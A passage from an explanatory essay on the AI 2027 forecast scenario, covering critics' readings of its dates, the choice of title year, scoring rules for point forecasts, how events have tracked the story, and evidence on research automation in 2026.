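The shared talking points are also weak evidence that officials took 2027 as a firm prediction. A government that expected AGI in 2027 might want more data centers and a lead over China, but so might one that expected only better software and weapons. A policy based on the date would require something to be ready by then, such as a plan for automated AI research or an agreement with Beijing. None of the officials quoted here announced such a deadline.

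### Did critics acknowledge the later medians?

Marcus described AI 2027 as the scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and "in short order kills us all", and said its date had been officially postponed. He did not mention the medians the authors had published in April 2025. The authors' medians had moved later, so "postponed" was partly right, but he measured the delay from 2027, which had not been Kokotajlo's median since January 2025.

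Marcus's original objection had not depended on the date. In an earlier review, which he quoted in November, he gave a very small chance that events would go exactly as described and a vastly higher chance that they would not. The authors would have agreed, since they had called the story one of many possible futures.

Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not come this decade. A median of around 2030 means roughly even odds by the end of the decade, so Marcus overstated their agreement. His own forecast was much firmer: he wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". If Kokotajlo's forecast had a median of mid-2030 and the same spread as the earlier worked example, it would have left about a one-in-three chance of AGI before that term ended. Altman, as quoted to Congress, thought AGI would probably arrive during the term.

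The blogger Taylor Gordon Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, treated the end of 2027 as the test of the scenario. He opened by calling its predictions "way off" and imagined himself gloating over eggnog at Christmas 2027, without mentioning the medians. Yet Kokotajlo, the author known to have given 2027 the highest probability, thought there was about a 60% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. Lunt did publish his own predictions so that readers could check them, as Alexander had hoped critics would.

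Gyges's title, *AGI: Probably Not 2027*, has a similar problem, because at publication Kokotajlo would have agreed with it. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter S.K. pointed out that Kokotajlo was already working on a version of the story set around 2032. Gyges replied with an argument about China and did not address the date or the medians.

Gyges's main objection would still apply after a correction, though. S.K. suggested reading the story as a sequence of events that would begin whenever AI became capable enough, rather than in January 2027. Gyges replied that nobody has any idea how to predict when such things will happen, and that this made the exercise hard to justify. Gyges also doubted that high scores on coding tests would lead to faster research, and thought the productivity gains so far were marginal and hard to measure. If these doubts are right, a median of 2030 is no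 better founded than a most likely year of 2027.

Other critics read the dates correctly. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms noted that nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicted, with the possible exception of Jurkovic. Jurkovic replied that he didn't either, and that his median for AGI was in the second half of 2028. Titotal told readers that the story was not the median forecast of any of its authors before criticizing the model behind it. Harms and Titotal still thought the forecast was flawed, but their objections don't depend on confusing the mode with the median.

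Gyges reported reading the scenario "pretty closely" but still misunderstood the progress multiplier, thinking it meant that OpenBrain was 50% faster than its competitors. The 50% was relative to OpenBrain working without AI help. The page explained this in a collapsed section, which Gyges admitted to having missed.

Mowshowitz, who was much more sympathetic to the project, was wrong about when Kokotajlo changed his median. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, his response to titotal, he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved it from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the change came before publication and quoted the scenario's first footnote. Mowshowitz had the right median, but his error made it look as though Kokotajlo's forecast had started moving later almost as soon as the scenario came out.

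## Was it reasonable to name the scenario after its most likely year?

Some of the sharpest complaints about the title came from people who knew the medians. They worried that if 2027 passed without the events in the scenario, the authors and other people who warn about AI would lose credibility. They did not accuse the authors of hiding their views. The authors had fair reasons for setting the story in 2027, but those reasons justify putting the year in the title less well. Kokotajlo has since said that a title without the year would have been better.

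### A warning that expires too early

On 11 April 2025, eight days after the launch, the LessWrong user Randaly called the name "very odd" in *Comments on AI 2027* because the forecasters' own medians were all later than 2027. Randaly argued that if the project was a warning, the forecasters' own beliefs implied that it would be "falsified immediately before it is needed".

The forecaster in the earlier worked example, whose most likely year is 2027 and whose median is April 2030, sees a 75% chance that the milestone will come after 2027. If it does, there is about a 40% chance that it will come within the next three years. Anyone who dismissed the warning at the end of 2027 would be ignoring it during those years.

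Randaly accepted that precise forecasts hold people's attention and make predictions others can check, but saw no reason to present only one very precise story that its authors didn't think was very likely.

Kokotajlo has said that setting the story a year later would not really have changed its implications. That seems right, but Randaly's argument about funding suggests that a longer delay would matter. Randaly calculated that, under the scenario's assumptions, one company's research spending would grow from $70 billion in 2027 to $528 billion in 2030. Randaly thought spending was much more likely to fall by a factor of ten or more. If so, a company that needed three extra years might never finish, and a story set in 2030 would need an explanation of who funded those years.

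The complaint came up again in March 2026, in the comments on *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. A commenter named Nick asked why the authors had not chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's, and found the choice of the most likely year slightly disingenuous. Nick also pointed out that even 2030 sounds extremely soon to the general public. A later date would therefore have kept the story relevant for longer with little loss of urgency.

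Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, was harsher. In the discussion under his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he described the title as "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of "more cooperative actors". Ord also expects some people to write off the wider community, not only the authors, when 2027 comes. The authors could reasonably risk their own reputations, but it is harder to justify risking those of people who had no say in the title.

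Yudkowsky had not complained about the title before the launch because he expected a complaint to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked.

### Lifland's rule for choosing a year

Lifland told Nick that he saw nothing wrong with using the most likely year, as long as it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the forecasters were open about doing so.

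The title passes the first part of Lifland's rule, since the authors' estimates of the chance of arrival by 2027 ranged from about 20% to Kokotajlo's 40%. The rule also excludes some very early dates that result mainly from uncertainty, because the most likely date in a lognormal forecast falls at a lower percentile as the forecaster becomes less certain. In the earlier example, the forecaster with a σ of 0.9 has a mode at the 18th percentile, which is acceptable. The forecaster with a σ of 1.2 has a mode in mid-2026, at about the 12th percentile, which is too low.

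The rule can show that 2027 was an honest choice, but not that it was the best one, because the rule gives the most likely year no advantage over other years in the permitted range. For the forecaster with a σ of 0.9, that range includes at least part of every year from 2027 to 2037, including 2029 and 2030, which Nick preferred.

Lifland didn't really claim that the choice was reasonable. He agreed with Nick that forecasters should make such decisions by considering their effects, and added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. In his AXRP interview, he said the name made people focus on timelines more than the team had expected. He thought this was partly good, because many readers came to believe that AI could advance very quickly, which was part of the message. Others focused on 2027 exactly, or were annoyed that it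 wasn't the team's median date.

### Can a footnote correct a title?

The second part of Lifland's rule is openness, for which AI 2027 relied mostly on its first footnote and the supplement. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that AI 2027 was "obviously not a confident prediction" of AGI in 2027 and that this was clearly stated on the website.

The footnote is a good answer to anyone who suspects AI 2027's authors of dishonesty, and Randaly had found the later medians within eight days. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about the title, which concerns people who never reach the footnote. Many of them heard of the scenario and its title from a news story, a podcast or the video that 80,000 Hours made from it for a mass audience, while the footnote appeared only on the website.

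In April 2025, Max Harms predicted in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people would look back on the scenario and think it too fast, because some unlikely event or other would have caused a delay. He knew of no way to prevent this, and blamed it largely on how few people understand predictions. He still wished the authors had predicted the backlash somewhere more visible than a footnote.

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum later disagreed about whether readers or authors were at fault. One wrote that authors always list a dozen caveats and readers always ignore them, and called AI 2027 a great example. The other replied that what readers ignore depends on how authors present their results. The authors later added a clarifying note to the foreword, which supports the second view because they would not have needed the note if the footnote had been enough.

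### Should forecasters warn about an early date?

When Nick called for caution, the commenter Linch replied that caution could equally mean warning people about a serious risk that may arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is below 50%. Lifland later said he gave this point some weight.

Ord argues that a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year would be irresponsible to carry on as if it won't. Kokotajlo's least confident co-authors gave about the same chance of arrival by 2027, so a warning about that year was justified on their views as well as his. But a mayor who warned the town would presumably mention the 20%. Linch's argument supports writing about 2027, but not naming the year without the odds.

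Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had some influence on the project, gave another defense in the discussion with Yudkowsky. He thought people who believe AI is coming very soon should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and that the forecasters "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen".

Habryka's second reason is hard to combine with the claim that 2027 was obviously not a confident prediction. If the authors thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027, its absence then would be only slight evidence that they were wrong. They can't fully accept a large loss of credibility if the year passes without AGI while also pointing out that they expected this.

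### Does a precise story invite better criticism?

One commenter on Ord's essay defended the date by comparing the scenario to a project plan. You might expect a job to take six months even though the steps you can list add up to four, because you allow two months for delays you can't specify. The six-month estimate is better for scheduling around the job, but the four-month plan is easier to follow and criticize because every week in it has a stated purpose. On this reading, 2027 is when the listed steps would finish, and the later medians include the allowance for delays.

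Nick replied that the date with the allowance is surely the date if things go as expected, and that 2027 is the date if every improvement arrives without a setback. Both descriptions are fair, and they suggest different uses for the two dates. A colleague who checks the steps needs the four-month plan, but someone who reads only the title will take it as a schedule.

In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $140 billion in 2027, which Randaly considered implausible. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, replied that AI 2027 was "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", on the faster side of what the team expected. If Randaly only meant that $140 billion was too high as a median, Dean wrote, "then I think we all agree!"

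A critic could find this frustrating, since the same reply would deflect a complaint about almost any number in the story. But Dean also asked whether Randaly would still object if AI became as capable as the scenario describes. Randaly would, and the two then had a more useful disagreement about how quickly capable AI leads to sales. Randaly argued that large companies often take longer to sign a software contract than the three to nine months by which OpenBrain leads its rivals. They would have had trouble getting that far without a specific company, lead and revenue figure to argue about.

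The year also drew attention away from the rest of the story. Lifland estimated that the timelines model had taken about 5% as much work as the scenario, and was surprised that so much of the serious criticism was about the model. He told AXRP that the response to AI 2027 was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected, but that he was disappointed it had inspired so few high-quality alternative scenarios and follow-ups. Other commenters thought the attention to dates was predictable, since a very early date was the most striking thing about the project.

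### Would people have read a later year differently?

Ord thinks that when forecasters name a single year, most people hear it as the point at which they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, rather than as the median, as forecasters may hope. He wrote that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like three to five.

If he is right, readers would have taken "AI 2030" just as literally as "AI 2027". The later year would have been less likely to pass without the event, but more likely to come after it. The worked example shows the trade-off:

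| Year in the title | Milestone comes before that year | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| 2030 | 48% | 8% | 44% |
| 2035 | 77% | 3% | 20% |

This forecaster would have to title the scenario "AI 2035" to cut the chance of an embarrassing miss to 20%, but would also see a 77% chance of AI arriving before 2035. A warning with so late a date is nearly useless, because the danger will probably have come by then. Randaly objects that a warning can expire too early, but choosing a later date to prevent this can easily make the warning too late. The year 2030 is a sensible compromise, though there would still be a 44% chance that the milestone would not be reached by the end of that year.

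It would also have been unclear whose median to use, and both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's shifted later by years within nine months. Newspapers could have reported a delay under any of these titles. The most likely year moved less. In early 2026, Lifland told AXRP that it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. A title based on the most likely year would therefore have gone out of date more slowly than one based on a median. This supports the authors' choice, though they don't seem to have made the argument themselves.

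A commenter, Boaz, told Kokotajlo not to worry about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody expects it to remain a normal technology, nobody will hold the year against the authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. By November 2026, when the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the first case looked much more likely than it had at publication. But Randaly was worried about a case Boaz left out, in which AI still looks fairly ordinary at the end of 2027 and changes everything in 2028 or 2029. In that case, calling it "AI 2029" would have helped a great deal.

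### A range, several stories or no date

One forum commenter suggested that a title like "AI 2027–2047" would make the uncertainty harder to ignore, and added that even this range would understate it. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. A title with those dates would be hard to remember and would give readers little idea of when to prepare. The middle half of the worked example's forecast, from late 2027 to mid-2034, would be a more usable range. But a range doesn't suit the story well, because each event in it has a single date.

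Publishing several scenarios would have matched the authors' beliefs better. Ord divided Kokotajlo's 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts by US presidential term: a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Three or four stories set in different terms would have made it very hard to mistake any one of them for the forecast.

Scenarios set in later years would also have taken a lot of work, because a later story can't reuse much of an earlier one. Ord noted that by 2035 the world could have different leading AI companies, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American designs, double-digit unemployment and a war over Taiwan. AI 2027's two endings both branch off in October 2027, so they showed uncertainty about what would happen but almost none about when. A page or two sketching how the story might go if coding were automated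 in 2030 would have taken much less work than a second scenario, and would have shown readers that the date was in doubt.

The team could have chosen a title without a year. They held a survey to choose the name, and Kokotajlo's favorites, in order, were "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He liked the first because it echoed his successful 2021 post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Others had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight, he thought that only his third choice, the one without a year, would have been better than "AI 2027".

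That title had problems too. One commenter objected that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence is like, and nearly all of it is about the path to powerful AI. Another thought that no alternative would have attracted as much attention as "AI 2027". This is plausible, but nobody can check it, because the scenario's famous blogger's prose, well-known lead author and frightening ending may also have attracted attention.

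Removing the year from the title would not have kept it out of the discussion either. Every chapter of the story is dated by month, and even the web address proposed for the undated title was superintelligence2027.com, so journalists would have found 2027 quickly. Yudkowsky's experience suggests how hard it is to avoid being tied to a date. He said he had mostly responded to other people's timelines by saying that nobody knows, but a commenter in his discussion inferred a median of about 2028 to 2030 from an old bet and a tweet. Still, a reader who finds a date inside a story is more likely to see the material around it than one who has only heard the title.

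The authors could also have kept "AI 2027" and put the subtitle of Alexander's launch post, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", at the top of the scenario without rewriting anything.

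## Would the end of 2027 without automated coding prove the authors wrong?

Reaching the end of 2027 without automated coding would not prove the authors wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance thinks it will probably not happen, so its absence can't refute the forecast. It can only make the forecast look worse than one with a lower probability, and for AI 2027 the difference would be small. The outcome is still unknown because 2027 has not begun.

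### What a single outcome can show

Suppose that in April 2025 one forecaster gave automated coding a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and another gave it 5%. Their chances of it not arriving by then were 60% and 95%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If it does, the evidence favors the first by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A reader who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should be 61% confident in the second if automated coding doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, but 89% confident in the first if it does.

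Another common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better.

| Chance given to arrival by the end of 2027 | Brier score if it doesn't arrive | Brier score if it arrives | Non-arrival favors the 5% forecaster by | Arrival favors this forecaster over the 5% one by |
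|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | | |

The 20% row matches the authors with the lowest estimates. If automated coding did not arrive by the end of 2027, that would hardly distinguish their forecast from the skeptic's. It would favor their forecast over the 40% one by a factor of only 1.3.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 40% and 0.36 for saying 5%. Kokotajlo would therefore have had no reason to give a lower number just because the event would probably not happen.

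However, his 40% was for AGI, which includes the ability to code, so he must have given automated coding at least that chance, and probably a higher one. If he gave it 55%, its absence would favor the 5% forecaster by a factor of 2.1.

Evidence from waiting builds up slowly. The forecaster in the earlier worked example has a median wait of five years from April 2025. If a second forecaster has the same σ but a median of 20 years, the milestone's absence at the end of 2027 is 1.3 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. That ratio rises to 1.8 at the end of 2029 and 2.7 at the end of 2032, and it is still below 4 at the end of 2035.

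The end of 2027 will be a harder test of the authors' latest forecast than of the one behind the title. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If "probably" means 70%, a 2027 without one would favor a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance over them by a factor of 3.2.

### Scoring a bare year

A title like "AI 2027" gives a date without a probability, which makes the forecast harder to score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed why with a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always forecasts the true mean. The "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

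The statistician knows the most and has the lowest average squared error. But the pessimist has a lower average absolute error, 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist does best when each error is divided by the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error because forecasting the median minimizes it, and the median of this skewed distribution is less than half the mean. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge as the statistician but is told the scoring rule in advance, does at least as well as the others under every rule.

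Gneiting concluded that a single-number forecast can be judged fairly only if the forecaster knows the scoring rule beforehand or has been asked for a particular statistic, such as the mean or the median. In the worked example, the same beliefs give a mode in mid-2027, a median in April 2030 and a mean in late 2032. If the milestone arrived in mid-2029, these dates would be off by about two years, nine months and more than three years respectively. Someone who thought the dates came from three different people would rank the median well above the other two, although all three express the same forecast.

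The authors did say that 2027 was their mode, or most likely year, but a mode is awkward to score. When the forecast is a calendar year, it can be scored with a rule that counts all misses as equally bad. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, note that this is essentially the only rule that works for such a list of separate options. Under this rule, the forecast scores no better if automated coding arrives in January 2028 than if it arrives in 2060.

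Separating good forecasters from slightly worse ones also takes a very long record. In the worked example, 2027 is the right answer about 13% of the time and 2028 about 12%. A judge would need thousands of similar forecasts to see that 2027 was the better choice, and the title of AI 2027 is only one forecast.

When a forecast is for an exact date instead of a year, no scoring rule can reliably reward a forecaster for stating the mode. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler proved this, settling a question Gneiting had left open, and showed that it holds even if every forecast is a smooth curve with a single peak. Their proof uses curves that are almost flat. For example, two forecasters might both spread their belief nearly evenly over 2027 to 2035, one with a tiny bump in 2027 and the other in 2033. Their modes would be six years apart, but they would expect practically the same thing, and no outcome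 could show which of them was right.

Some quantities that can't be scored directly can be calculated from others that can. The variance, for example, follows from the mean and the mean of the squares. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) showed that, under fairly weak conditions, the mode can't be calculated from directly scorable quantities.

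A judge can, however, score the middle of the most likely period of a fixed length. If an error of up to a year either way were allowed, 2027 in the worked example would have a 36% chance of counting as correct instead of 13%. Gneiting also describes a rule from research on patient survival, which accepts a prediction if the true wait is between half and twice the predicted one. Under that rule, the best answer in the worked example is April 2030, which has a 56% chance of being accepted, compared with 40% for mid-2027. A judge who allowed for near misses in proportion to the wait would therefore have preferred the median to the year in the title.

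### How closely have events followed the story?

AI 2027 also made many smaller predictions that readers can check before 2027 ends. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined separate estimates for the numerical predictions and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They still used that figure in their April forecast, but in August the AI Futures Project raised it to 70–90%.

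The individual results were mixed:

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What the authors found |
|---|---|
| AIs score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading companies are worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
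| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of other companies | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| China's best models are about six months behind | The gap was about seven months |
| The leader can protect itself against crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents |

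The authors thought their chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. They are not China experts, but thought they would probably have heard if the Communist Party had consolidated the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority.

The authors' largest error was about public attention. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no progress, although they thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier and wondered whether another measure would have been better. They may be right, but it is easy to find fault with a measure after missing a prediction. The error matters little for dating automated coding, since voters' inattention doesn't slow AI progress.

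Estimates of the overall pace depend heavily on the method of calculation. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% of the predicted pace by averaging over categories of prediction. They put less trust in the mean and median of the individual predictions, 75% and 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their original graph, which contained an error.

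Before the August calculation, the authors dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise from 65% may therefore come from this change and not from faster progress.

The authors were also grading their own work, and some of the predictions they got right were easy. They admitted that the story's description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

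### From a pace to a date

The AI Futures Project turned the pace into a forecast with a formula in a footnote:

Date of the Automated Coder = (2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25

The story starts in April 2025 (2025.25), and the formula uses the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later, as the date when it reaches the Automated Coder (AC). At 75% of the story's pace, the same progress would take 2.33 years and end around the start of August 2027, which the authors call mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 2.92 years and end in early 2028.

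The same calculation works for superintelligence, which the race ending reaches at the end of 2027:

| Pace compared with the story | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

At every pace in the August range, the AC arrives in 2027 and superintelligence arrives after 2027. But these dates are sensitive to small choices. The story's superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the AC, arrives in March 2027, and using March instead of January as the target would make the 75% date about three months later.

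The formula assumes a constant pace, but progress could speed up or slow down. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. With this taken into account, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030. That may be why, in April, the AI Futures Project gave 2028 for automated coding, while the simple formula gives the end of 2027.

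Progress may, however, have sped up since the story began. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had. If so, an average going back to April 2025 would understate the current pace. The November estimate put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the story. That is hard to reconcile with the August grading, in which the speed-up of research was one of the measures furthest behind.

A constant ratio is also a strange assumption for this scenario, because the comparison so far covers only the period before the intelligence explosion. In the race ending, the progress multiplier rises from 3 to 2,000 during 2027. If real AI gives less help early in that process, the later steps could fall behind by much more than 25%.

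Kokotajlo used the method cautiously. In August he moved his date for the AC only one month earlier because of it.

### Can good short-term predictions settle the argument?

Even if the story's smaller predictions had all come true on time, people who expect AGI much later would not have to change their minds. The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025, from a survey run by AI Digest. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

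Their median predictions for AI's performance on technical tests were mostly good. For example, they predicted a score of 40% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the best AI scored 40.7%. Their predictions about AI's effects in the world were much worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

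People who expected such AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI pointed out that two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what the scores mean. That is an important disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

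The pace comparison has the same limitation. It measures whether AI is moving along the path in AI 2027, but not whether that path leads to automated coding at the point AI 2027 predicts. What AI can do inside the companies that build it is better evidence on that question.

### Where automation stands in late 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labor.

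People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. A human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without help:

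| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still described humans as central to AI development, although some of its researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

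By these figures, OpenAI does not have an Automated Coder. A company that lost its human engineers could not rely on agents that fail at three-quarters of an important kind of coding. But agents have improved a lot since March. If their odds of success keep growing at the same rate, they would complete about 87% of the tasks in both rows of the table without help by the end of 2027. This is a crude projection from two data points. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and an Automated Coder would have to handle tasks that take much longer than a day.

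Evidence from Anthropic suggests faster automation. In early November, the company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI research by AIs as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the survey that Epoch AI scored, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also wrote that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, but called this a naive extrapolation.

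Anthropic may not be typical. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even if the estimate for Anthropic is correct, it would not mean that coding there was fully automated, because a company can double its rate of progress while it still needs its engineers.

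### Who will decide whether it has arrived?

The forecast may be hard to score at the end of 2027, because it may be unclear whether the milestone has been reached. No company is likely to fire all its engineers to find out whether it has an automated coder, and outsiders can't see most of the relevant data.

METR had unusual access to Anthropic but still could not determine how much AI was helping. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it. OpenAI used an AI to judge whether its agents had succeeded and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Tests of public models are becoming less useful, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,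 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The authors' current forecasts also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI responded to a security incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. A pause that short would hardly excuse a missed forecast, but a six-month pause might, and the forecasters have not said how long a pause would have to be for their forecasts to no longer apply. If governments or companies impose a long pause in 2027, the absence of automated coding at the end of that year will be little evidence against the authors' November 2026 forecasts.

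The milestone could also come just after 2027 ends. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds that month and no other company gets there first, the warning will seem to have expired at the end of 2027, about three months before the milestone, as Randaly feared.

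## What makes a dated forecast easier or harder to read correctly?

People read a forecast more accurately when it gives numbers as well as words and when related numbers appear side by side, although many still misread it. The evidence comes from experiments with elections, snowstorms, official statistics and climate reports. None of the experiments tested AI 2027, and their results apply to it only partly, because people can't watch hundreds of similar technology forecasts succeed or fail, as they can with weather forecasts.

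### A story can seem likelier than its ending

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events happen. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

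Students in Canada had made the same mistake that April. Half of a group of 245 put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America drowning more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. The other half put the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%. A plausible cause makes an outcome easier to picture, and people seem to take that ease as a sign that the outcome is likely.

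AI 2027 gives a cause for nearly every event in its story. Someone who finishes it may therefore think superintelligence in 2027 is more likely than someone who has only heard the claim does, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies the Istanbul result to futurists in the same way.

However, the experiment shows only that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent. The lower estimate may have been the mistake, because analysts who read nothing about Poland may have overlooked one way for relations to break down. A story that points out such a path can improve an estimate as well as inflate it. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to judge probability, partly because scenarios lead people to expect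 that a plan will succeed through a series of likely steps rather than fail in one of many unlikely ways. Harms made much the same objection to AI 2027 four decades later.

No one knows how large the effect is for a scenario as long as AI 2027. The test scenarios were one sentence long and added a single cause, and some of the stranger events in AI 2027 could make readers more skeptical. The experiments also measured what people believed about an event, whereas the argument over 2027 is largely about what people thought the authors believed.

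Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make fewer mistakes when asked for counts instead of percentages. They asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65% of the students gave it the higher figure. When the psychologists asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. The share fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

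The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people make far fewer errors about probability when they think in frequencies instead. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathized with this approach but not with Gigerenzer's wish to discredit Kahneman and Tversky's earlier findings. Rewording the heart attack example in frequencies removed most of the errors, but a quarter of the students were still confused.

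The forecaster in the earlier worked example could say that the milestone arrives before 2027 in 12 of 100 possible futures, during 2027 in 13 and later in 75. This wording would suit the AI Futures Project's results well, because its model simulates thousands of futures. Readers who knew that a story set in 2027 described one of those 13 would be less likely to mistake it for a firm prediction.

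### Two numbers that look alike

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Each person saw a candidate's expected vote share, the candidate's chance of winning, or both. With the polling error the researchers assumed, a 55% vote share meant an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the 55% vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw only the 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

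Many people did not distinguish the share of the vote from the chance of winning, and 38% of the whole sample gave the same number for both. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% repeated it, to within a point, as the share of the vote, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers. Adding a two-point margin of error changed neither what people expected nor how sure they were.

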